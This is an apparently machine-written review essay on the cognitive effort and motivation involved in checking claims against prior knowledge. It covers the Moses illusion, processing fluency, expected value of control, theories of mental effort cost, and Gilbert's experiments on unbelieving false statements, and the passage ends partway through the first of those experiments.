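# The effort and motivation needed to check claims against what one already knows

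## What it takes to check a claim against what you know

People often accept false claims that they have the knowledge to reject. Psychologists have studied this since at least the early 1980s, mostly with trivia statements, trick questions and news headlines. A common explanation is that checking a claim takes mental effort, which people make only when they have a reason to. In internal checking, a person compares the claim with what they already remember or believe. In external checking, they look for evidence elsewhere, for example by searching the web or asking someone.

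Fazio, Barber and colleagues, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, count the fact that the Pacific is the largest ocean on Earth among those that most people know. Yet Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, report that readers often see nothing wrong with a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, even though they later show that they know the right answer. Psychologists call this failure to use stored knowledge "knowledge neglect".

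### The steps of a check

To reject the Atlantic statement from memory, a reader has to notice that there is something to check, retrieve a relevant fact, compare the claim with it, and decide whether the mismatch is bad enough to call the claim false. If memory does not settle the matter, the reader can consult outside sources. Each step can fail in its own way, but the division is partly a convenience. In practice the steps overlap, and people sometimes answer a trick question and notice the trick a moment later.

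People easily fail to notice that a claim needs checking because they normally accept what they are told. Schwarz and Jalbert (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, trace this to ordinary conversation, where listeners assume that a speaker is truthful, relevant and clear unless something suggests otherwise. If the Atlantic statement appears in the middle of a story about a sailing voyage, nothing prompts the reader to ask whether it is true.

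Retrieval fails when the reader never learned the fact, learned it wrongly, or cannot bring it to mind at that moment. Comparison can also fail, though this is less obvious, and much of the evidence comes from a trick question: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" The usual reply is "two", even from people who know that the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in Erickson and Mattson's original experiment, which used four questions of this type, people who had the relevant knowledge fell for the error 52.3% of the time. The experimenters had told them that some questions might be unanswerable.

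*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) presents evidence, mostly from earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit, against three explanations for why people miss a wrong name in a question. The first is that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. If so, catching errors should be easier than ignoring them, but people who had to catch errors were slower and made more mistakes than people who only had to answer the gist. The second is that people skip over the name, but they spent as long reading the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, if anything longer. The third is that people fail to retrieve the relevant fact, but studying the facts beforehand made their answers better and faster without helping them catch more errors.

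The remaining explanation was that the comparison itself fails, and Kamas and colleagues concluded that people accept a partial match between the question and what they remember. Moses, a biblical figure, is similar enough to Noah to be accepted, while Nixon never would be. People presumably accept the Atlantic for the same reason, since it is a very large ocean, though not quite the largest. This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as strong as the list of alternatives, but it does attribute the failure to something other than ignorance or careless reading.

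Readers can also set the wrong standard for how much mismatch is too much. In one experiment, Kamas and colleagues had students study the relevant facts with either the key name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals") or the answer in capitals ("Noah took TWO animals"). Students who had studied the capitalised name caught 75% of the faulty questions, against 63% for the capitalised answer, but they did slightly worse on the sound questions. The conditions did not differ reliably on a measure that combines both kinds of error. Kamas and colleagues inferred that the students had become readier to call any question faulty, without getting better at telling which ones were. The experiment had only 27 usable participants, and the shift in readiness was not itself statistically significant.

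*Audiences' acts of authentication in the age of fake news*, by Tandoc, Ling and colleagues, drew on open-ended survey answers from 2,501 Singaporeans. Respondents said they usually relied first on their own judgement of the source and the message, and turned to outside resources when that gave no definite answer. If so, someone who already feels sure of a fact has no reason to look it up. But Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, a review of research on how people decide what is true, cite evidence that people who get used to searching the internet will look up even easy facts, such as the name for the centre of a hurricane. Searching can also introduce errors. Search engines match keywords, so a search for "flat Earth" can turn up doctored pictures of a wall of ice at the planet's edge, and the searcher then has to judge those results too.

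### Telling true from false, and leaning one way

The experiment with capital letters shows why researchers distinguish discernment from response bias. Discernment is the difference between how people treat true and false items. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false", whatever the item.

Suppose Ann calls 90% of true statements true, but also 60% of false ones, while Ben calls 40% of true statements true and 10% of false ones. Ben accepts far fewer falsehoods, but he is harder to convince in general and also rejects most of the truths. The gap between true and false items is 30 percentage points for both of them. Signal detection theory, a method for separating ability from bias, expresses this with two formulas. Let *H* be the share of true items that a person calls true (hits), let *F* be the share of false items that they call true (false alarms), and let *z* convert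 a proportion into units of the normal curve. Discernment is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), which is about 1.03 for both Ann and Ben. Bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is about −0.77 for Ann and +0.77 for Ben, where negative values mean a tendency to answer "true". Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, point out that an intervention to improve discernment would probably do little for someone like Ann, whose problem is a low threshold for accepting claims. They add that the threshold can also be lower for claims that suit a person's opinions.

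Ann's lean is called truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. It is usually modest. Brashier and Marsh report that in their experiments people rated unfamiliar claims an average of 0.30 points above the midpoint of a six-point scale, and rarely called them "definitely true".

People show the opposite of truth bias when they judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they were somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. Truth bias therefore depends on what people are judging, and perhaps on how much they trust the source. Such studies are limited in what they can show about everyday belief, because the accuracy scale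 prompted participants to assess each claim, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that it needed checking.

### Five questions about truth

Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, say that when people evaluate a claim, they usually ask at least one of five questions. People can answer each question analytically, by looking for relevant information, or intuitively, by going with how the claim feels.

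| Question | Analytic answer | Intuitive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compatible with what I believe? | Recall what one knows and compare | Does it read smoothly, or make me stumble? |
| Is it coherent? | Work out whether the parts fit together logically | Does the story flow? |
| Is the source credible? | Consider the source's expertise and interests | Does the source feel familiar and trustworthy? |
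| Do others believe it? | Consult polls or ask people | Does the claim feel familiar? |
| Is there much evidence for it? | Look for studies and news reports, or search one's memory | Does some evidence come easily to mind? |

A reader might check analytically whether the Atlantic statement fits what they know by picturing a world map and comparing the Atlantic with the Pacific. An intuitive check only requires reading the sentence, and "Atlantic", "largest" and "ocean" go together well enough that nothing seems wrong.

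The intuitive column rests largely on processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to read and understand. Fluency depends partly on content, since a claim that contradicts what a reader believes takes longer to read, but also on things that have no bearing on truth. Schwarz and Jalbert describe an experiment in which people more often judged a statement true when it appeared in dark blue on white than in a pale blue that was hard to read. In another experiment, Song and Schwarz asked people the Moses question, and 88% missed the error when the typeface was clear, compared with 53% when it was hard to read. People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) tested whether knowledge prevents this effect, and used the Atlantic sentence as an example.

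People can even judge how widely an opinion is shared by its fluency rather than by how many people voice it. In a study by Weaver and colleagues, participants who read an opinion once in a group discussion estimated that 57% of people shared it. The estimate rose to 72% when three different speakers voiced the opinion, and to 67% when one speaker repeated it three times. Fluency can also outweigh evidence. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about the outcome of a battle in Nepal and then listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten thought of more ways but judged a different outcome less likely, apparently because the ways were hard to think of.

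Answering the five questions analytically therefore protects people better against false claims than answering them by feel. Analysis draws on different information for each question, so a claim that passes one can fail another. The questions come close to being a single question when people answer by feel, so a familiar, simply worded falsehood can pass all five.

Fluency is still a reasonable cue to truth. Brashier and Marsh note that people hear the one true version of a fact, such as that Buenos Aires is the capital of Argentina, more often than any single false version. In ordinary life, then, statements that are easier to process are more likely to be true. People seem to learn this from experience, and they adjust when experimenters give them feedback that reverses the relationship.

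### Base rates, feelings and memory

Brashier and Marsh instead sort the cues to truth into three groups by source. The first is base rates, or what a person expects before considering a particular claim. Most statements in daily life are true, so it is reasonable to start out inclined to accept the next one. The second is feelings, which include fluency and mood. Some evidence suggests that sadness makes people less inclined to trust a claim just because it is easy to read. The third is consistency with memory, including memory of facts and of who made the claim.

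This adds to the five questions by explaining why a reader might accept a claim before asking anything about it. It also separates memory, the only one of the three that holds the fact about the Pacific, from cues that merely tend to go along with truth. For the Atlantic statement, the base rate and the feeling of ease both favour acceptance. Brashier and Marsh propose that people search memory for relevant knowledge when a statement feels hard to process. Schwarz and Jalbert likewise hold that the first intuitive impression determines whether a closer look follows. On either account, a false claim that reads smoothly is dangerous because the reader never reaches the knowledge that would refute it. Brashier and Marsh concede that existing models set only two cues against each other at a time, whereas a customer in a car dealership faces slogans, photographs, a salesman's motives and their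 own excitement at once.

### Why people do not check

Someone may not question the Atlantic statement because they do not know which ocean is largest. They may know, but be reading in a hurry or while half listening to another conversation. Or they may have the knowledge and the time but not care, because the answer does not affect them. With a claim about politics or their own health, they may also prefer not to find out that it is false.

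These reasons call for different remedies. Pfänder and Altay observe that teaching people to spot false news makes sense if they lack the skill, but that if they have it and believe false news anyway, the problem may be motivation or attention, which education will struggle to fix. Researchers try to separate the reasons by testing people's knowledge, giving them a second task or a deadline, and paying them for correct answers. The effort explanation concerns people who have the knowledge. In Schwarz and Jalbert's account, which involves both attention and motivation, people go beyond accepting a claim when the topic matters to them and few other things compete for their attention.

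But some failures don't fit any of these reasons neatly. Cantor and Marsh asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the experimenters had printed the errors in bold and underlined them. Skipping the words probably doesn't explain these failures.

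### Fast and slow thinking

Much of this research distinguishes intuitive thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberate thinking, which is slower and takes more. Many authors call them "system 1" and "system 2". On the traditional view, intuition supplies a quick answer, and people who are unwilling or unable to deliberate keep that answer. On this view, accepting the Atlantic statement is intuitive and rejecting it takes deliberation.

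De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes the assumption that some answers can be reached only through deliberation. In a standard example, people who want to draw a red marble choose between a small tray of 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray of 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. The traditional explanation is that working with the ratios requires deliberation. De Neys reviews studies of logical, moral and cooperative decisions and finds no solid ground for claiming that only deliberation can produce the answers traditionally attributed to it.

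The traditional view also has trouble explaining how people know when to deliberate. If intuition gives people no sense of the correct answer, it is unclear why they would doubt their first one. De Neys suggests that intuitive processing includes a running measure of uncertainty, and that deliberation starts when the uncertainty passes a threshold. This fits well with the idea that difficulty with a claim leads people to look at it more closely.

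Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, question whether intuitive and deliberate thinking involve different processes. They had 128 people choose the better of two stocks in 60 tasks, using predictions from four experts of known reliability. Half were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and half to take their time and reflect. Deliberation made people slower and brought their choices closer to the rational standard, but it did not change the mix of strategies they used, and one model fitted most participants in both groups. All the information was on the screen, so the study provides little evidence about the effort of retrieving a fact from memory. The results suggest that slower thinking can improve a judgement without being a different kind of thinking.

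### Which steps cost effort?

If deliberation is not a separate process that people have to start, then it is too simple to call checking effortful. When a reader stumbles over a claim because of its content rather than its typeface, some comparison with memory must already have taken place before the reader decided to check anything. Researchers call this kind of assessment validation. It happens during comprehension, as the reader registers whether a statement fits the text so far and their own knowledge.

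The central question is whether all of checking takes effort or only some steps do. If all of it does, distracted readers should miss even obvious falsehoods. If the first comparison takes little effort, readers should notice many false statements without meaning to, and the effort should come later, in recalling a fact that does not come readily to mind, rejecting a claim that feels right, or leaving the page to search. The answer also affects how much motivation can help. Readers who weigh effort against its likely benefit, as in the expected value of control theory, may work harder when more is at stake. But that helps only if something has made them doubt the claim. A reader who accepted Moses in place of Noah has no doubt to follow up, however much they want the right answer.

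## Theories of mental effort and when checking is worth its cost

Expected value of control theory is an account of how people decide how hard to think. "Control" means cognitive control, the mental processes that keep a person working towards a goal despite distractions or stronger habits. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "green" printed in red and have to name the print colour. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. Similarly, people accept a smoothly worded claim by default, and it takes control to search memory for a reason to reject it.

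Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that people weigh the likely payoff of control against its cost:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The "signal" is the mental action a person might take and how intensely they take it. A reader who meets the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean could keep reading, or could compare the claim with a remembered map, briefly or carefully. The "state" is the situation, including how hard the comparison is and how tired the reader feels. The outcomes include catching the error, missing it, or rejecting a true claim. Each outcome has a probability (Pr) that depends on how hard the reader tries, and a value, such as the embarrassment of repeating the mistake. The sum adds up the values, weighted by their probabilities, and the last term subtracts the cost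 of control, which rises with its intensity. According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest total.

Suppose a reader would judge a claim correctly 70% of the time without effort, 90% of the time with some effort, and 95% of the time with a lot. Some effort costs 1 unit and a lot costs 2.5. The best choice then depends on what a correct judgement is worth:

| Effort | Total if being right is worth 4 | Total if worth 10 | Total if worth 100 |
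|---|---|---|---|
| None | **2.8** | 7 | 70 |
| Some | 2.6 | **8** | 89 |
| A lot | 1.3 | 7 | **92.5** |

Checking a claim is not worth the effort when the claim matters little. Moderate effort is worthwhile when it matters more, but only high stakes justify the extra effort needed to gain the last five percentage points of accuracy.

### What the payoff depends on

The value of an outcome includes its later consequences, which the theory multiplies by a discount factor between zero and one. This matters for checking because a false belief often does no harm until someone acts on it. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe an experiment that may show such discounting. Participants learned to press keys to earn two kinds of lemonade, and symbols associated with each kind made them press more for it. The experimenters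 then made one lemonade taste bad. Participants who had to drink their earnings after each block of trials stopped responding to the symbol for the spoiled lemonade. Among participants who took their earnings away in bottles, the symbol lost its influence at first but regained it in the second block. Eder and Dignath suggest that the bad taste counted for less when it was delayed, but they acknowledge that they applied the theory after seeing the results.

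Checking a claim is also worth the effort only if the effort makes a difference. Shenhav, Fahey and Grahek (2021), in *Decomposing the motivation to exert mental effort*, distinguish two ways it may not. More effort may not improve performance, as when a reader searches their memory for the sizes of the oceans but never learned them. Better performance may also not improve the outcome, as when a reader will never use the fact or expects friends to ignore any correction. Both readers have little reason to check, even if they dislike being wrong and find thinking easy.

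In *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested part of this in three experiments with 100 participants in total. Before each Stroop trial, a cue showed how much money was on offer and how much the payment would depend on performance rather than chance. Participants responded faster when more money was on offer and when their performance counted, without becoming less accurate. In two of the three experiments, money also made a reliably larger difference when performance counted. The effects were small, at about 5 to 15 milliseconds in the first two experiments. Responses in the second experiment took roughly 650 milliseconds. Participants in a Stroop task are also told exactly what to exert control over, unlike readers who come across a false claim in the middle of a story.

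Incentives can change the kind of control people use as well as the amount. In an experiment that Shenhav, Fahey and Grahek describe, higher rewards for correct answers led people to favour both speed and accuracy, while higher penalties for errors led them to favour accuracy over speed. Earlier studies cited in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* found similar effects. If this applies to checking claims, people who fear embarrassment over a false post may check more than people who hope for praise for a good one.

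Deciding whether a claim is worth checking takes effort too, and doing it for every sentence would make reading impractically slow. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people instead learn to roughly estimate the value of cognitive control from features of the situation, and update their estimates after seeing how things turn out. Their model explained the results of five experiments on attention and interference better than two simpler learning models did.

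A reader might learn from experience that the weather forecast needs no checking and that an email about an unpaid fine does. But learning requires feedback, and people who accept a false claim often never find out. Skipping the check will then seem to have done no harm, so people probably learn to value checking too little when errors stay hidden.

The 2013 paper also attributed the calculation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Researchers still disagree about what that region does, as Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, but the argument about checking does not depend on the answer.

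### Why effort might be costly

The formula includes a cost of control but does not explain where that cost comes from. According to *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a review of the field, most researchers agree that mental effort is aversive, but it is unclear why people experience control as costly. *The Sense Of Effort* (Székely and Michael, 2020) compares several explanations, some of which are compatible.

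One explanation is that effort uses up a limited supply of energy. If so, people would check the first few posts in a feed more carefully than the hundredth, whatever the posts said, and would recover after a rest. Some early experiments supported this. In one, participants who had to avoid common letters while writing were later worse at recalling digits in reverse order than participants who had written freely. But attempts to replicate such effects have raised considerable doubts, and a demanding task may increase the brain's energy use by only about 1%. Székely and Michael add that people try harder when the reward is larger, which should be impossible if the supply had run out. A defender could answer that people ration the supply before it is gone, but the theory would then have to explain how they ration it, and that explanation would look a lot like weighing effort against benefit.

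Another possibility is that tasks that draw on the same mental representations interfere with one another, so the brain uses control to limit how many of them run at once. People would then stop checking when the check overlaps with something else they are doing. Someone adding up a bill should find it harder to check a claim about a date than someone folding laundry would. A related explanation is that working memory in adults holds only three to five meaningful units at a time, so a check that involves several facts fails when other material takes up the space. Székely and Michael object that although limited capacity explains why people cannot do everything at once, neither explanation accounts for the effect of rewards, such as people doing more when they are paid.

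The effect of rewards on effort is easier to explain if the cost of effort is an opportunity cost, meaning the loss of whatever else a person could have done with their attention. A higher reward for one task makes the alternatives less attractive by comparison. On this view, people stop checking when something better comes along, even if they aren't tired, and carry on when they have nothing else to do. The loss can be quite small, such as whatever a proofreader might have noticed by glancing around the room. Székely and Michael also discuss a proposal by Musslick and colleagues that concentrating on one task makes it slower to switch to another, so people who expect to switch soon should concentrate less. If so, a feed that changes subject every few seconds is a poor setting for careful checking. Opportunity cost does not obviously explain why people would do worse on a second task after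 a demanding first one, though the failed replications may mean there is little to explain.

Finally, control may be costly in itself. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen assume this intrinsic cost, citing evidence that people avoid demanding tasks and will even give up some reward to do so. If so, people would skip some checks even when they are rested, undistracted and have nothing better to do. The assumption fits this behaviour, but it describes the cost more than it explains it.

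The explanations of mental effort differ most in what they imply would help people check claims. If effort depletes a resource, a break should restore checking. If a competing task interferes with checking, removing that task should restore it. If checking feels effortful because it means giving up other activities, having fewer tempting alternatives on the screen should help. If effort is unpleasant in itself, it would remain so after any of these changes, and only an easier check would reduce the unpleasantness.

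Checking also takes time, even when the thinking is easy. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) treat this time cost as separate from mental cost, and argue that studies of mental cost need to isolate it from time cost. For example, if people stop following links when pages load slowly, this shows that they value their time, but gives little evidence about whether they dislike thinking.

### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

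Evidence that people avoid effort does not show whether effort feels bad. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, a 2024 meta-analysis by David, Vassena and Bijleveld, examined this question directly, using 170 studies that covered 358 tasks and 4,670 participants. The tasks ranged from sorting images on a computer to flight simulation and robot-assisted surgery. After each task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. One item asks, "How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?" Another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed the person felt.

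Groups that rated their task as more effortful also rated it as more frustrating, with an association of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues tested whether 15 characteristics of the tasks and participants changed this association. Only region did, with a somewhat weaker association in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. They concluded that mental effort is inherently aversive.

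Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider that conclusion premature. They argue that the effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. Difficulty could be frustrating for reasons unrelated to thinking, such as the prospect of failure. They also say it is unclear whether the studies included self-initiated thinking, which theories of intrinsic motivation predict will feel better as it becomes more intense.

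The meta-analysis partly answers the second objection. In 117 of the tasks, participants could decide how to plan or carry out the work, and this made no significant difference. But choosing a route in a driving simulator is different from choosing to drive. The objection about difficulty seems harder to answer with these data. Each data point was also the average of a group on one task, so the result shows that effortful tasks tend to be frustrating, not that a given person feels worse the harder they think.

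This matters for checking claims because people do it for different reasons. An employee who has to verify a list of figures resembles the participants in these studies, but someone who looks up an odd fact out of curiosity does not and may well enjoy it.

Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, used choices instead of ratings. Their participants repeatedly chose between a memory task and painful heat on the forearm. In the memory task, they saw a series of items and had to say whether each one matched the item a set number of steps earlier, from zero to four. Vogel and colleagues adjusted the task to each person's ability and the temperatures to each person's sensitivity. Both options lasted 20 seconds, so nobody could save time by choosing the heat.

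Participants chose the heat about 28% of the time. They chose it more often as the memory task became harder, and less often as the heat became more painful. Their choices best fit a model in which the unpleasantness of effort grows with the square of the difficulty level. In that model, going from level three to level four adds more than twice as much unpleasantness as going from level one to level two.

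The experiment is good evidence that people avoid demanding mental work for reasons other than the time it takes, but it does not show that effort is a kind of pain. Participants chose the memory task faster when the heat on offer was more painful, but they did not choose the heat any faster when the memory task was harder. Most checks are also very different from keeping track of items four steps back. If unpleasantness grows with the square of difficulty, recalling which ocean is largest should be barely unpleasant, and only checks that involve several facts or a chain of reasoning should be seriously so.

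### What a check is worth

The value of checking a claim, before subtracting the effort it takes, is the expected loss from error that the check would prevent. Suppose that accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one each cause a loss of 10 units, and that a check always gives the right answer. Without checking, a reader who is 90% sure of a claim will accept it and have a 10% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the check is worth 1 unit. For a second claim that the reader is only 70% sure of, the check is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. If the effort of a check is equivalent to a loss of 2 units, the reader should check the second claim and accept the first without checking.

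Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true and *L* the loss from an error. A perfect check is worth *L* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), which is highest when the reader is undecided (*p* = 50%). When *p* is below 50%, a reader who doesn't check would reject the claim, so the check protects against rejecting something true.

Accepting false claims can be rational. If a reader is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, and that confidence is justified, ten of them should be false. Accepting them all would result in 100 units of harm from errors, while checking them all would take effort equivalent to 200 units, so the reader does better to accept them all, including the ten that are false. An observer who sees only those ten might attribute them to laziness. However, this calculation counts only the reader's own losses. If the reader passes the claims on, other people bear some of the harm, so the amount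 of checking that is best for each individual may be too little for the group.

Misplaced confidence leads readers to check too little or too much. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of claims of which only 70% are true. Each check seems to be worth 1 unit but is worth 3, so the reader skips checks that would take only 2 units of effort. Over 100 claims, the reader loses 300 units to errors that 200 units of checking would have prevented. Fluency can cause this kind of overconfidence. Underconfident readers make the opposite mistake and do checks they do not need.

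Higher stakes do not always lead overconfident readers to check a claim. If a reader is 99% sure of a claim and the loss from an error rises from 10 to 100, a check still seems to the reader to be worth only 1, which is less than the effort it takes, valued at 2. This is one reason to expect mixed results from experiments that pay people to be accurate.

Real checks are also imperfect. Suppose a check gives the right verdict 80% of the time, for true and false claims alike. A reader who is 70% sure a claim is true should follow the verdict, which cuts their expected loss from 3 to 2, so the check is worth 1. The check is worth nothing to a reader who is 90% sure, because even after a verdict of "false", the claim would still be more likely true than not, and the reader would accept it anyway. So people who distrust fact-checkers, or their own memory, have less reason to consult them.

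Wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it are rarely equally harmful, and this can lower the value of checking. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a mushroom is safe, and that eating a poisonous one would mean a loss of 1,000 units, while throwing away a safe one would mean a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 from eating it and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 from throwing it away. Without a check they will throw it away, so identifying the mushroom with certainty is worth only 3.5. Ignoring a doubtful headline may likewise do little harm. If so, a low rate of checking does not mean that people believe everything they leave unchecked.

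The calculation counts only the practical use of the answer, as does the expected value of information model in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. People who simply like to know things will check more than the calculation predicts.

### Being confident enough

According to the heuristic-systematic model of persuasion, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken and colleagues developed in the 1980s, people can process a message systematically, by examining its arguments, or heuristically, by applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". According to the model's sufficiency principle, people keep thinking until they are as confident as they want to be for the purpose at hand. Someone might stop at the first search result for a restaurant's opening hours because being 80% sure is enough, but keep checking the dose of a medicine until they are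 99% sure.

On this principle, people think more when the confidence they want rises, for instance because the decision becomes more important, or when the confidence they have falls, for instance because they are given a reason for doubt. These two changes correspond roughly to the loss and the probability in the value-of-checking calculation. The confidence people want may also depend on which conclusion they prefer, which is separate from wanting to be accurate.

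The simplest version of the sufficiency principle leaves out how much effort the last bit of confidence takes. Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, present a model that includes this effort. A quick, automatic process first gives a person a rough idea of which option they prefer and how sure they are. The person then invests the amount of effort *z* that maximises *R* × *P*(*z*) − *αz*, where *P*(*z*) is the confidence they expect to reach, *R* is how much they care about being confident, and *α* is the cost of a unit of effort. They stop when the cost of a little more effort would exceed the value of the added confidence. In an experiment, participants rated items, chose between pairs of them, and then rated the items again. Lee and Daunizeau report a quantitative link between effort, confidence and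 changes of mind.

These were choices between items that people liked more or less, so no answer was objectively wrong. For factual claims, it matters whether a confident reader is also right. A reader who thinks until they feel sure will stop early when a false claim feels familiar, and under the sufficiency principle they have no reason to go back.

People also differ in how much thinking they are willing to do. Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. The questionnaire that measures it includes statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." David and colleagues describe a study in which people who scored high remembered more of a text's arguments on a surprise memory test, which suggests they had put more effort into reading it. The evidence that they enjoy the effort is weaker. In a 1996 review of more than 100 studies,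 some of those that compared need for cognition with enjoyment of a task found the expected correlation, and others found none. In terms of the formula, need for cognition could mean a lower cost of control or a higher value placed on understanding, and a memory test can't show which.

Some of the difference may come from experience. Research on "learned industriousness" suggests that effort becomes less aversive when it has often led to rewards. In one experiment, rats that had to run back and forth along an alley five times for a reward later worked harder at pressing a lever than rats that had to do so only once. Each group had only five rats, and the experiment measured their behavior rather than how aversive they found the effort. David and colleagues expected people with more education or work experience to find effort less frustrating for the same reason, but found no significant difference.

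Need for closure, a concept associated with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, is the desire for a definite answer and a dislike of uncertainty. It is not simply the opposite of need for cognition, since a person can enjoy puzzles and still hate leaving one unsolved. Its effect on checking probably depends on whether the person has found an answer yet. People with a high need for closure may look something up quickly because doubt bothers them, but they tend to settle on the first clear answer and resist reopening the question. A study that measures only whether people check could therefore miss the effect, which should show up in how many sources they consult and how they respond when sources disagree.

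### What would count against a cost account

The theory that people weigh the costs and benefits of mental effort can be made to fit almost any result, because whether or not people check a claim, one can infer afterwards that the larger of the two was whichever explains their choice. Shenhav, Fahey and Grahek acknowledge a version of this problem. When one person demands more money than another to do a difficult task, researchers often infer that the first finds effort more costly, but that person may instead expect to do badly or be more afraid of failing. They recommend simulating people who differ in known ways to see whether results from a given task could distinguish between these explanations.

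Fitting a model to choices after they are made can also mislead. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, a 2026 paper, disputes an earlier report that people use a new kind of control when choosing between options. As the title suggests, a model that leaves something out can make ordinary behaviour look like a strategic adjustment.

The remedy is to measure the parts separately and make the prediction beforehand. Researchers can ask people how sure they are of a claim before offering a check, set the loss from an error, and use a different task to estimate how strongly they avoid effort, as Vogel and colleagues did with heat. The account then predicts that people will check more when the check is easier or more reliable and when they are less sure of the claim, and that they will give up when success is impossible. In a study that David and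 colleagues describe, participants' cardiovascular responses, a sign of effort, increased as a task became harder but dropped off when it was impossible. A theory in which effort simply rises with difficulty would not have predicted the drop.

The account would be hard to defend if people who doubted a claim still did not check it when they knew that a quick, reliable check could save them a large loss. The same would be true if making checks easier did not lead people to check more, or if people were as likely to check claims they were sure of as claims they doubted when the stakes were equal.

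The effort account cannot explain some failures. When students missed errors printed in bold and underlined, a failed comparison, as with the Moses question, explains the result more directly. The effort account could attribute it to the students feeling certain, which would make a further check seem worthless, but unless someone measured that certainty beforehand, this only redescribes the result. The account also cannot explain failures in any part of checking that turns out to take little effort.

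## Load and interference experiments on whether disbelief takes extra work

Psychologists can test whether rejecting a claim takes more effort than accepting it by distracting people as they take the claim in. If both take the same effort, distraction should disrupt them equally. If rejection requires an extra step, distracted people should believe some claims they would otherwise have rejected. The best-known experiments date from 1990, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret them.

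### Descartes and Spinoza

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested two competing views of belief, taken from the philosophers René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. On the Cartesian view, people first understand a statement without taking a position on it, then assess it, and then accept or reject it. On the Spinozan view, understanding a statement includes accepting it, and people who later assess it and find it false have to "unaccept" it. On this view, someone who hears that soft cheese will lure an armadillo out of a thicket believes it for a moment before rejecting it.

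Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library that has to keep fiction apart from nonfiction. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a new novel that nobody has read yet has no tag and so looks like nonfiction.

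The two libraries give different answers only if something interrupts the librarians before they finish tagging. If someone then asked about the new novel, the Cartesian librarian would say that she doesn't know what it is, and the Spinozan librarian would call it nonfiction. By the same reasoning, on the Spinozan view, interrupting people as they learn that a statement is false should make them remember it as true, but interrupting them as they learn that a statement is true should cause no error. The Cartesian view gives no reason to expect people to mistake false statements for true ones more often than the reverse.

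### Made-up words, smiling faces and glarks

In the first experiment, 35 students learned what they thought was Hopi vocabulary. They saw 28 definitions, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. After most of the definitions, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. The Hopi words were made up, so the students could judge the definitions only by these labels. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

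The tone made almost no difference to accuracy on the true definitions. Students identified 55% of them correctly without it and 58% with it. On the false definitions, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Students remembered 33% of the interrupted false definitions as true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones, but interruption did not make them more likely to remember true definitions as false.

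Three results suggest that the students had not simply forgotten the interrupted definitions and guessed "true". They were no more likely to mistake a definition for a new one if it had been interrupted. When they wrongly claimed to recognise a new definition, they called it false (8%) more often than true (3%), so they did not seem to favour "true" when guessing. They were also no slower to answer questions about interrupted definitions, though they might have been if they were less sure. This evidence is reasonable, but the experiment was small. Each student saw only two interrupted false definitions, and the increase in false definitions remembered as true was not quite statistically significant on its own (p = .067).

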